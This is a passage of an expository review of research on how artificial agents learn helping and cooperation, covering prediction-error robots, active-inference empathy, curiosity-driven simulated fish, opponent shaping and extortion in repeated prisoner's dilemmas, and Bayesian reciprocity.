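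The method also assumes that agents value the same things. To test what happens when they don't, the researchers made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Each agent now misjudged the rewards of some of the others, but the poorest agent still earned more in groups that used estimated rewards than in groups that used true ones. With inequity aversion, for example, it earned 224 instead of 117. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest, so their return was about twice as high, whether the group used estimated or true rewards.

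This is a mild test, because everyone still wanted apples and the agents that could see the difference in value didn't act on it. An agent that applies its own reward model to others puts everyone's outcomes on a common scale, but only by assuming that others feel about those outcomes as it does. If apples made a neighbour ill, a benevolent agent that likes apples would still count every apple the neighbour ate as a gain. *Social drives 1* describes the same mistake in people, who sometimes push others into situations they would enjoy themselves.

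## Prediction error as a motive for social behaviour

An agent that judges others' situations with its own reward model still won't help anyone unless evolution or a designer gives it a social term. Developmental roboticists at Osaka University proposed a motive for helping that doesn't require estimating anyone's reward. They suggest that infants help because an action that stops halfway conflicts with their prediction, and finishing the action removes the conflict.

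### Changing the forecast or changing the world

Prediction error is the difference between what an agent predicts and what it observes. Suppose an observer predicts that a neighbour will put her berries in a basket, but she keeps holding them. The observer can revise its predictions so that its error is smaller next time. It can also put the berries in the basket for her, so that they end up where it predicted.

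Nagai (2019), in *Predictive learning*, argues that these two responses lead to different abilities. Infants learn to recognise their own bodies and reach for things by revising their predictions, and they come to imitate and help by performing the actions they predict. Nagai assumes that young infants don't yet fully separate themselves from others, so when they see someone reach for a toy, they predict their own next movement.

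Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats action as a way to bring about expected or preferred observations. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025), a simulated infant learns what its body usually feels like. A sticker on its body then produces an unusual sensation, and the infant reaches for the sticker to restore the usual one.

A passive observer has no motive to make its forecasts come true. A designer who wants it to do so has to give it actions and a rule for using them.

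### A system that finishes what others start

Baraglia, Nagai and Asada built such a system in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (2014). It watches people complete actions and stores the steps in a tree, along with the objects each step requires. Each step, such as "reach for", leads to the steps that have followed it, such as "grasp", and the system counts how often it has seen each step. When it sees a step, it predicts the most likely next step for which the necessary objects are present.

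If that next step doesn't come, the error grows:

PE = β · P · (1 − e^(−O)) · (1 − e^(T − t))

P is the probability of the predicted step, and O is the number of times the system has seen it. T is the average duration of the current step, and t is the time since it began. The factor β is 0 until t exceeds T and 1 afterwards. Once the error exceeds 0.6, a threshold the researchers chose by trial, the system performs the predicted step itself.

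Suppose the system has seen two people reach for a ball and then grasp it, so P = 1 and O = 2. If a third person is still reaching two seconds after the usual time, the error is (1 − e^(−2))² = 0.75, and the system grasps the ball. If only half of all reaches had led to a grasp, the error could never exceed 0.5, so the system would do nothing however long the person struggled.

The researchers combined six kinds of step with eight objects or object states to define fourteen actions, such as carrying a ball from a table to a box. The system received symbolic descriptions of these actions instead of camera images. After training on completed actions, it observed attempts that failed because an object was out of reach or something was in the way.

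| Training | Average maximum error | Acted | Helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 actions, once each | 0.38 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 6 actions, twice each | 0.56 | 33.3% | 7.1% |
| 8 actions, twice each | 0.66 | 45.2% | 11.9% |
| 12 actions, three times each | 0.77 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 14 actions, four times each | 0.76 | 54.8% | 19.0% |

The percentages in the bottom row correspond to acting in 23 of 42 failed attempts and helping in 8, so even the most experienced system helped in only about a third of the cases where it acted. More experience also cut the average delay before the system acted from 10.4 to 3.6 seconds.

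Only a fifth of the most experienced system's unhelpful actions came from wrong predictions. In the rest, the system predicted the person's next action correctly, but performing that action didn't help. *State Prediction for Development of Helping Behavior in Robots* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2015) gives the example of a person who fails to reach a ball. The system correctly predicts "grasp" and grasps the ball itself, so the person still doesn't have it. The paper proposes predicting the resulting state of the world instead of the next action, so that the error disappears only when the person's goal is reached.

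### From simulation to a robot

Baraglia (2016), in *Prediction Error Minimization for the Emergence of Prosocial Helping Behavior*, extended the model to a robot that learned from its own actions instead of watching others. This version drops O from the formula and sets the threshold at 60% of P. P now appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the error crosses the threshold 0.92 seconds after the usual time, regardless of how certain the prediction is.

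The humanoid robot iCub watched five people in ten trials as they started to push a toy car or cover a marker. It completed the push in 80% of trials and the covering in 100%. The average error when it acted was about 0.27, too low to trigger any action under the fixed threshold of 0.6. These tasks were also easier than handing over a ball, because the car ends up in the same place whoever pushes it.

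In a later study, 18 people did tabletop tasks with a robot that predicted states. Baraglia reports that differences in perspective no longer caused problems. But 14 of the 18 liked the robot least when it waited for a large prediction error before helping, and some called it "lazy" or "hesitant". Thirteen preferred it to help whenever it could.

### What infants do

The model was an attempt to explain a series of experiments by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. In *Altruistic helping in human infants and young chimpanzees* (2006), they found that 18-month-olds readily helped strangers for no reward in various situations, such as when an adult dropped something and couldn't reach it, or tried to put books in a closed cabinet with both hands full. Three young chimpanzees also helped, though less reliably. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that such helping requires both an understanding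 of the other's goal and an altruistic motivation.

Baraglia and colleagues doubted that empathy had to be the motive for helping. They cite a study in which 18-month-olds helped ball-shaped figures, which lacked human-like bodies, reach their goals. The model also reproduces a pattern in infants' development in which 14-month-olds mainly help with out-of-reach objects and older infants help in more complicated situations.

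Other findings fit the prediction-error account less well. Fourteen-month-olds almost always hand over an out-of-reach object instead of keeping it, whereas the 2014 system would keep it. Warneken and Tomasello note in their study of 14-month-olds that some children comfort people in distress as early as 12 months, but comforting doesn't complete any interrupted action. According to Baraglia, 18-month-olds help more after seeing photographs that suggest affiliation, but the error formula has no term for how the infant feels about the other person.

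Warneken and Tomasello, in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that infants who were given a material reward for helping later helped less than infants given praise or nothing. They take this as evidence that early helping is intrinsically motivated. Reducing prediction error would count as an intrinsic motive, but in the model a past reward does not affect the error, so this motive cannot explain why the rewarded infants helped less.

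### Why completing an action may not help

The system completes the action it predicts, which may not be good for the other person. If a man who is trying to give up smoking opens a packet of cigarettes, as he has done thousands of times, and then stops, the prediction error rises and the system takes out a cigarette for him. It cannot tell whether he has changed his mind or failed to finish the action. Similarly, when a participant withdrew a hand and tried to start a different action, the iCub robot went ahead with the step it had predicted earlier.

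Familiar suffering causes no error either. If a neighbour goes hungry every day, an accurate observer predicts her hunger and has nothing to correct.

An observer can also remove the error by looking away or by learning to expect failure. If the 2014 system counted failed attempts and half of all reaches failed, P would drop to 0.5 and the system would stop helping. It acted in the experiments because its designers had chosen action as its only response to a large error, rather than changing its forecast or looking away.

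Defenders of the theory accept part of this criticism. Nagai describes the motivation as "non-social" and writes that infants only appear to help, without intending to. Baraglia calls helping a by-product, accepts that there may be other motives, and says that the robot experiments cannot prove that the theory holds for infants. On this reading, the theory explains how helpful behaviour might begin without claiming that infants value anyone's welfare. Baraglia suggests that social motives develop later and make children help more proactively.

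Nagai's theory also offers a reason why infants don't look away. Other people share the infant's surroundings and behave in broadly similar ways, so their behaviour is slightly beyond what the infant can predict. This moderate error motivates infants to keep interacting with people and learning about them, which reduces the error further. That would explain why infants keep watching, but not why they would finish someone's action instead of waiting to see what happens. It also doesn't resolve the example of the smoker.

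### Empathy in an active-inference agent

Active inference can include concern for others more directly. Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents playing 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent chooses actions that lower its expected free energy, G, a score that combines how bad the expected outcomes are with how little the agent expects to learn. Leaving out the learning term, the score for an action is

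G_social = (1 − λ) G_self + λ E[G_other]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers set and E is the average over the partner's predicted moves.

The paper's abstract describes an agent that reconfigures a single model to switch between its own perspective and its partner's. The implemented agent instead has two models with the same structure, one for itself and one for its partner. It scores each action from both perspectives at once, without switching between them, and blends the scores using λ.

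Active inference usually describes preferences as predictions of the outcomes an agent favours. Here the designers set them to payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so G_self is the negative of the agent's expected payoff. The motive to cooperate comes from giving weight to the partner's payoff, not from surprise at the partner's behaviour. The food-sharing experiment similarly coupled one agent's drive to another's need.

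With these payoffs, one-sided empathy leads to exploitation. If the partner cooperates, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so it is worthwhile when 3λ > 2(1 − λ), or λ > 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by only 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so it is worthwhile when λ > 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 that always takes the better option will therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, while one with λ below 0.2 will always defect. If they meet, the more empathic agent gets 0 in every round and the other gets 5. Because λ is fixed, being exploited doesn't make the first agent less empathic.

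The simulated agents choose with some randomness, so the change is more gradual. When the partner's λ was 0.5, both players cooperated in 10% of rounds if the agent's own λ was 0.1, 44% at 0.2, 86% at 0.3 and 99.5% at 0.5. Mutual cooperation therefore required enough empathy from both players, but not equal amounts.

Better prediction did not produce more cooperation. In one version, the agents used past moves to learn about their partners, including how empathic they were. At λ = 0.3, this reduced mutual cooperation slightly, from 87.0% to 85.6%. That fits the payoffs, since an agent needs a higher λ to cooperate with a partner who is sure to cooperate. Planning further ahead had a larger effect. When both agents had λ = 0.3, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced mutual cooperation from 78.2% to 59.7%. At λ = 0.7, it fell only from 100% to 96.5%.

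Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge a "motivational gap" in their model, because it doesn't explain where λ comes from. They suggest that agents could learn λ from experience, for instance by lowering it when a partner exploits them. But they add that this would not ensure concern for others, since an agent might learn to model its partners closely just so it could exploit them. They think concern for others would require something like a social need that the agent could satisfy only if its partners did well.

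### Seeking what is hard to predict

Prediction error can also attract an agent. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) compares real zebrafish with artificial fish that were raised in a virtual tank and rewarded for encountering things they could not predict. Real zebrafish come to prefer the colouring of the fish they grew up with, whatever their own colouring.

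The reward comes from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which contains two small networks. One infers which action the fish took between two consecutive camera images. Training on this task produces an image encoding that emphasises what the fish's actions affect. The other network predicts the encoding of the next image from the current encoding and the action. Its error is the fish's only reward, so the fish learns to move in ways that keep producing prediction errors.

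Four orange fish grew up together in one tank and four blue fish in another. The researchers then switched off all learning and placed each fish between an orange shoal and a blue one. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the familiar colour. Five of the eight spent over 90% of their time there, and the other three between 55% and 63%. When all eight swam together, they separated by colour.

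McGraw and colleagues explain how a taste for surprise led the fish to prefer the familiar. The other fish were the least predictable things in a bare tank, so each fish learned to follow them. After learning stopped, the fish kept the habit even though it no longer earned a reward. The researchers expect that fish that kept learning would keep looking for new surprises and probably not prefer their own group. They compare the cut-off to the short period after birth when many young animals become attached to those around them.

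In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) repeated the experiment with four kinds of curiosity reward, all of which produced grouping and a preference for the familiar colour. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and cutting the reward to a thousandth of its strength weakened the preference. Most of the artificial fish had a much stronger preference than real zebrafish, which spent about 62% of their time with the familiar colouring. The researchers suspect this is because real fish also have to deal with hunger and other needs.

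Two of the added rewards didn't require the fish to predict what others would do. One measured how unfamiliar the current image was, and the other how much consecutive images differed. An agent can therefore learn to stay close to moving companions without any model of their goals. The same explanation would apply if it stayed close to a lifeless object that moved unpredictably.

A curious agent has a reason to watch a struggling neighbour, because it finds the neighbour's unexpected behaviour rewarding. But curiosity doesn't motivate it to end the struggle, and an agent that wanted more surprises might even prolong it.

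## Cooperation with partners whose strategy must be inferred

Unlike curiosity or a dislike of surprises, self-interest can give an agent a dependable reason to help a neighbour, provided the neighbour tends to return favours. The agent cannot observe this trait directly and has to infer it from the neighbour's moves. Researchers have trained agents to do this in repeated games, and under some conditions the agents learned to cooperate even though their objective contained only their own reward.

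### Why independent learners end up defecting

Weis and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 2.

In the repeated game, cooperation can still pay if it makes the partner more cooperative. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q₁ after the agent cooperates and q₀ after it defects. Cooperating costs 1 now and adds 2(q₁ − q₀) to the expected reward in the next round, so it is worthwhile if

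2γ(q₁ − q₀) > 1

Against tit for tat, q₁ − q₀ is 1, so cooperating earns more than defecting when γ is above one half. Over 100 rounds without discounting, an agent that always cooperates earns 100, while one that always defects earns 2. Cooperating can also earn more with a partner that reciprocates less strictly, but with little discounting q₁ − q₀ has to be more than one half.

Two untrained agents choose almost at random, so the gap is close to zero. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 and brings almost nothing in return, so both learn to defect. After that, an agent that tried cooperating would only lose reward, because its partner has learned to defect whatever happens. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners 50 times in a version where mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection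 gives −2. The average reward was −1.98 per round.

Language models start out more cooperative, but the same kind of training makes them greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models to maximise their own reward in three social dilemmas. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not recognise it. Rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games.

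There are exceptions. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that two copies of a simple learner can move from constant defection to "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. The copies share one table of the returns they expect from each move. If the table starts with an optimistic estimate for cooperation, repeated mutual defection eventually pushes the estimate for defection below it, and both copies try cooperating together.

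This strategy is stable only if γ times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection exceeds the extra reward for exploiting a cooperator. Both amounts are 1 in the game used by Weis and colleagues and 2 in the berry-patch version, so the condition fails in both games for any γ below 1. Bertrand and colleagues studied pricing software, where such cooperation between sellers raises prices for customers.

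### Earlier methods that anticipate the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed that an agent should account for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. Their method, LOLA, chooses the agent's parameters θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its expected return after the partner's parameters θ₂ have changed by one learning step Δθ₂. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit for tat and averaged −1.06 per round. To calculate Δθ₂, however, the agent needs the partner's payoffs and either its parameters or a model of its policy fitted to its moves. It must also assume that the partner learns as if all other agents' parameters were fixed. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when the partner learns in any other way, as another LOLA agent does. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*,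 dropped the assumption by giving the agent a memory that spans many games, so it can observe how its partner learns. But they still had to divide the population into "naive" agents that update after every batch of games and learning-aware agents that update much more slowly.

### Predictive policy improvement

Weis and colleagues wanted to do without this division. Their agent's predictive network is recurrent, with a memory of 128 numbers. Since the actions it predicts are the agent's own, its forecast p(a | x) after a history x is also a first draft of the agent's policy. The agent improves this draft with the formula

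π(a | x) = p(a | x) exp(β Q(x, a)) / Z

Q(x, a) is the agent's own expected return after action a, estimated from the 15 simulated rounds. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers set β to 0.01, so each improvement is small. If the expected return from cooperating is 10 points higher than from defecting, a 50% chance of cooperation rises to 52.5%.

The agent then plays with the improved policy, and the researchers retrain the network from random weights on all the games collected so far. The network learns to predict the improved behaviour, which becomes the next draft. Training starts with 200,000 games between random strategies and goes through 30 such phases, each adding 20,000 games. Weis and colleagues call the method predictive policy improvement.

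During training, the agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers draw all five at random between 0 and 1. The agent must infer which kind of partner it faces from the moves alone. A game lasts 100 rounds, which the researchers consider long enough for networks this small to treat it as endless. This matters because a player that recognised the last round could defect in it without retaliation.

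With this mixture of partners, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other in the repeated game.

### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain this result with a chain of causes that Meulemans and colleagues had found in agents with explicit learning-awareness. They tested each link separately, using ten random seeds.

The first step was to train an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and switch to the best response without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, because the agent adapts using its memory of the current game.

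They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. For example, an extortioner might cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. With the payoffs above, a partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, more than the 0 it would get in the long run by defecting. The extortioner earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Extortion works only on a partner that adapts, because one that defected regardless would leave the extortioner with nothing.

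In the experiment, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, more than its partner but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Finally, the researchers paired two agents that had learned extortion. Within each game, each agent's extortion made the other more cooperative, and further training built this change into their weights until they cooperated.

The 60% rule shows why extortion doesn't last when both players use it. Each cooperates only 60% as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. Either could earn 0.2 by always cooperating, so both have a reason to become more cooperative. If they start to return every cooperation while still punishing defection, they are playing tit for tat and earn 1 each. But if one of them stops punishing defection, the other can gain by exploiting it, so mutual cooperation is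 not guaranteed.

Meulemans and colleagues found the same two pressures in their own agents. Training against naive learners moved the learning-aware agents from mutual defection towards extortion, and training against each other then turned extortion into cooperation. Groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. The researchers also used this mechanism to explain why LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few of their partner's learning steps ahead, but tried to extort each other and earned little when they looked many steps ahead.

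### Two changes that bring back defection

If the agents cooperate because they have to infer their partner's strategy, removing the need for inference should end the cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested this by telling each agent at the start of a game whom it faced. An agent facing a fixed strategy received the probabilities that define that strategy, and an agent facing another learning agent received a row of zeros. With this information, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.

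More information about the partner therefore led to less cooperation. An agent that can look up its partner's strategy has no reason to learn to adapt based on observed moves, so another learner cannot shape its behaviour. The two are then in the same position as independent learners.

In the second test, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so the agent trained only against another learner, and both again defected. For the predictive agents, this test also replaced the initial games between random strategies with random sequences of moves, so it does not show which change mattered. But they also ran both tests on agents trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, which had no initial games to replace, and those agents defected too.

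The standard agents, which had a similar recurrent network but no loss for predicting their partner's moves, also learned to cooperate when trained with the full mixture of partners. The result therefore requires varied, unidentified partners but not training to predict them. In the cooking game, agents without a prediction loss also learned to adapt to new partners by practising with varied ones. The predictive method still seemed steadier. When the researchers paired extortioners trained by the standard method, the pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection.

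These agents also infer something narrower than what their partners want. Both players have the same payoffs in every game, so an agent only needs to know how its partner responds to each move, not what the partner values. It could cooperate just as well with a machine that followed tit for tat and valued nothing.

### Language models and a built-in form of reciprocity

Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large models, which already learn in context and have seen a wide variety of behaviour in training. But models with both of these properties still became greedy when Piche and colleagues trained them with other learners, which suggests that the properties are not enough by themselves to produce cooperation.

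Piche and colleagues got better results with Advantage Alignment, a method that changes the learning rule. In ordinary training, an action becomes more likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at round t, written Aₜ, with

Aₜ + βγBₜ Σ γ^(t−k) Aₖ

where Bₜ is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over all earlier rounds k, and β sets the weight of the added term. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the added term reinforces actions that are good for the partner. If they have gone badly, it discourages such actions.

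The trained models cooperated, punished greedy players and held up against a greedy model trained against them. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning, was too cooperative, and greedy models exploited it. The researchers derive the rule from the assumption that the partner favours actions with higher expected returns, so it is meant to raise the agent's own return. Still, it comes close to building reciprocity into the training, and it requires the partner's advantages throughout training, whereas Weis and colleagues' agents used only what they could observe themselves.

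### Partners that can be exploited safely

This mechanism does not protect a partner that does not retaliate. Against an unconditional cooperator, defecting earns 2 per round and cooperating earns 1, so an agent that identifies such a partner should defect throughout. Weis and colleagues report that their agents mostly defected once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not resemble tit for tat.

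Defecting is the best response to most random strategies, even with no discounting. If a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and q₁ and q₀ are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap q₁ − q₀ exceeds one half in only one case out of eight, and in the other seven the agent does best to defect. The agents' experience with fixed strategies is therefore largely practice in defecting on partners who don't punish defection enough to deter it, yet this experience leads the agents to cooperate with each other.

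A partner that learns naively can also be exploited. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network, DUOS, to adjust an agent's policy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and experience. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds.

| Partner | DUOS cooperates | Partner cooperates |
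|---|---|---|
| Naive learner, at the end | 16.4% | 92.9% |
| Copy of itself, at the end | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Against the naive learner, DUOS roughly doubled its reward per round by changing its policy as the partner learned. When the researchers made DUOS use its final policy in every match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds.

DUOS cooperated with copies of itself partly because of how it was trained. For 40% of its initial training, it played against itself, and Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their payoffs, so neither could gain by taking reward from the other. In Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, DUOS failed to shape its partners. It learned like an ordinary independent learner, probably because the researchers had allowed it only a limited form of update.

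Being shaped can benefit the naive partner. In a two-player version of Cleanup, Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and attack less often, which left more apples to harvest. The naive partners did more than their share of the work but still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. The learning-aware agents were not rewarded for their partners' gain, which came about because cleaner water and fewer attacks benefited both players.

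### Inferring whether a partner shares one's concern for others

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, start from an agent that does value others' rewards, but only if it believes they would do the same. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator. Agent i chooses the action with the highest value of

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is the payoff of another agent j, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability that j follows this same formula. If agent i is certain of this, it counts j's payoff as fully as its own, and if it is certain of the opposite, it ignores j's payoff.

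The other possible types in the main simulations are selfish agents, which count only their own payoff, and altruists, which always count everyone's equally. The Reciprocator initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to another agent being of its own type and divides the rest equally among the other types. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that an agent acted by mistake.

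Suppose Alice can pay 1 to give Bob 3, and then Bob gets the same choice. Bob is a Reciprocator, and everyone does the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time. A Reciprocator in Alice's position would give, because 3 × 0.5 is more than the cost of 1.

| Alice's move | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish | Value to Bob of giving Alice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 1.97 |
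| Keeps | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Bob therefore gives if Alice gave and keeps if she kept. His choice resembles tit for tat, but it depends on what he thinks her move reveals about her. If Bob had kept earlier, Alice's keeping could be a Reciprocator's justified response, and he would count it less against her.

To judge this, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues end this regress by assuming that people who have seen the same events know that they have. Bob can then assume that Alice believes whatever an outsider would conclude from the events they both saw.

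### Evolution in changing games

The researchers tested the Reciprocator in a "Game Generator" in which no two interactions are alike. In each one, a player can do nothing or choose from a new set of options for giving up some of its own payoff to benefit someone else. The number of options varies, as do the amounts given up and the benefits. Tit for tat cannot play such games because they contain no moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect".

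In a simulated population of ten, agents occasionally switched type, usually by copying a type that earned more. When pairs interacted privately, the Reciprocator became the most common type if each pair met at least three times. With nine meetings per pair, it outcompeted selfish agents as long as fewer than about 30% of actions were mistakes.

It could also succeed when no pair met twice, as long as enough interactions were public for agents to judge one another by how they treated third parties. Mistakes in observing actions did more damage here than mistakes in carrying them out. Selfish agents took over when the misperception rate reached 7.5%, because agents who had seen different things still assumed they had seen the same thing.

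In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed with tit for tat, a more forgiving version of it, win-stay-lose-shift and several other strategies, including some designed for extortion. The Reciprocator was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when more than about 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Reciprocator withstood two to three times that rate. After a long record of cooperation, it treats a single defection as probably an accident.

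The Reciprocator infers other agents' types, but the researchers supplied its concern for others, the list of possible types and the initial trust of 0.5. The results held for other starting values of trust. Selection then favoured concern for others because agents that had it earned more. The simulations therefore give a reason why such concern could spread once it exists, but they don't show an agent acquiring it by learning to predict.

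Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a "parochial cooperator" because it values the welfare only of those it recognises as its own type, which excludes altruists. If Bob became certain that Alice would help anyone unconditionally, the formula would give her payoff no more weight than a selfish agent's, and he would stop giving to her whenever giving reduced his own payoff. He might take a long time to discover her type in private dealings, because altruists and Reciprocators both begin by giving, but he would learn sooner in public if he saw her help people known to be selfish.

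## Cooperation between agents that predict their own actions

The Bayesian Reciprocator looks for partners of its own type because it values their payoffs. An agent that values only its own reward can also have reason to care whether its partner resembles it, because if two agents think alike, each can learn something about the other's next move from its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, sets out a mathematical theory of agents that reason this way. The theory inspired Weis and colleagues' experiments with sequence models, where cooperation came from partners adapting to each other over many rounds. In the theory, similar agents can cooperate even in a single round, with no chance of retaliation.

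### One forecast for the agent and its world

A standard learning agent treats its own policy as separate from the world it is learning about. Its hypotheses describe how the world responds to its actions, and it revises them only after an observation. In this theory, each hypothesis describes a whole "universe", including how the agent itself will act, so the agent also revises its beliefs after its own actions.

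Suppose an agent at the berry patch thinks there is a 60% chance that its neighbour runs the same program. If it doesn't, the neighbour is unrelated and equally likely to make either move. The agent is also unsure what it will do. It considers four universes for one morning, and neither player's move affects the other's in any of them.

| Agent | Neighbour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.4 |
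| Cooperates | Defects | 0.1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0.1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, it can rule out the two universes in which it defects, which leaves a probability of four fifths that the neighbour cooperates. If the agent defects, the same reasoning gives a probability of one fifth.

The researchers measure this link with the logarithm of the ratio of the universe's probability to the product of the separate probabilities of the agent's policy and of everything else. For mutual cooperation this is log₂(0.4/(0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.68 bits. The average over all four universes, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the agent's policy and the rest of the world. Jaques and colleagues used mutual information to measure influence, but here neither player influences the other. The link comes from a common cause, such as a shared design, or from both players finding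 similar solutions to the same problem. If all four universes had a probability of 0.25, the link would be zero. The researchers prove that an agent without this link in its beliefs acts exactly like a standard one.

Expecting similarity can also improve an agent's forecasts. If both players cooperate, the agent's total prediction loss for the two moves is log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits, compared with 2 bits for an agent with unlinked beliefs. If the players choose different moves, the loss is 3.32 bits instead of 2. The linked forecast is never worse than the unlinked one when losses are averaged over universes according to the agent's own beliefs.

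### What an action causes and what it indicates

An agent can judge an action by what it would bring about or by what it would be evidence for. Philosophers call these approaches causal and evidential decision theory. They usually agree. Studying for an exam, for example, both helps a student to pass and is a sign that the student will pass. They disagree about the neighbour at the berry patch, as the expected payoffs show:

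| Way of evaluating | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential: the neighbour's move probably matches | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
| Causal: the neighbour cooperates half the time either way | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0 |

More generally, let p be the probability that the neighbour's move matches the agent's, whichever move the agent makes. The expected payoff is 3p conditional on cooperating and 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p conditional on defecting. Cooperating is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, that is, when p > 5/7 (about 0.71).

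For a causal reasoner, the agent's choice cannot change the neighbour's move, so defection is still the best response.

An evidential reasoner cooperates only if its own choice changes what it expects the neighbour to do. Expecting the neighbour to cooperate is not enough. If the neighbour cooperates nine times in ten regardless of what the agent does, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 4.6.

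Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it allows forms of cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and because it fits current prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent an intervention from outside. These reasons concern the rule's results and convenience, so they don't show that it is rational.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

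So far the agent has been given its beliefs. In practice it would have to learn about its neighbour while the neighbour was learning about it. Bayesian learning can still work here if the agent gives the true universe a nonzero probability from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The agent's forecasts then almost surely converge to the true probabilities, even if other learners keep changing the world.

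The condition is hard to meet when the world contains another agent of the same kind. Suppose Ada lists every policy that Ben might follow, and Ben does the same for Ada. Ada's best response to her list may be missing from Ben's list. If Ben adds it, his best response may change to a policy that Ada hasn't listed. If she adds that policy, her best response may change again. They need lists that already contain the best responses to those lists.

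AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, fails this test because its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could run AIXI itself.

The researchers avoid this problem with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer could. Every program on the agents' list of possible universes may consult it. The agents' forecast is a weighted average over all these programs, and an agent can ask the oracle whether, after a given history, this average gives a probability greater than p that the next bit is 1. By varying p, the agent can find the probability to within about a thousandth in ten questions. Since the programs may contain agents that also consult the oracle, Ada's forecast of Ben already accounts for Ben's forecast of Ada, and so on without end.

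An oracle that answers questions about the programs that use it can lead to a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above one half, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either answer would be wrong. Earlier work on "reflective oracles", which answer questions about individual programs, solved this by letting the oracle answer at random in borderline cases. If the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

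Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that their own oracle, the reflective universal inductor oracle, also exists. They show that reflective oracles can serve the same purpose, with different drawbacks. Reflective oracles let agents plan without limit and start from different beliefs, but they assign arbitrary outputs to programs that get stuck. The new oracle ignores such programs, but all agents must share the same initial beliefs, and each can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

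### Where the agents end up

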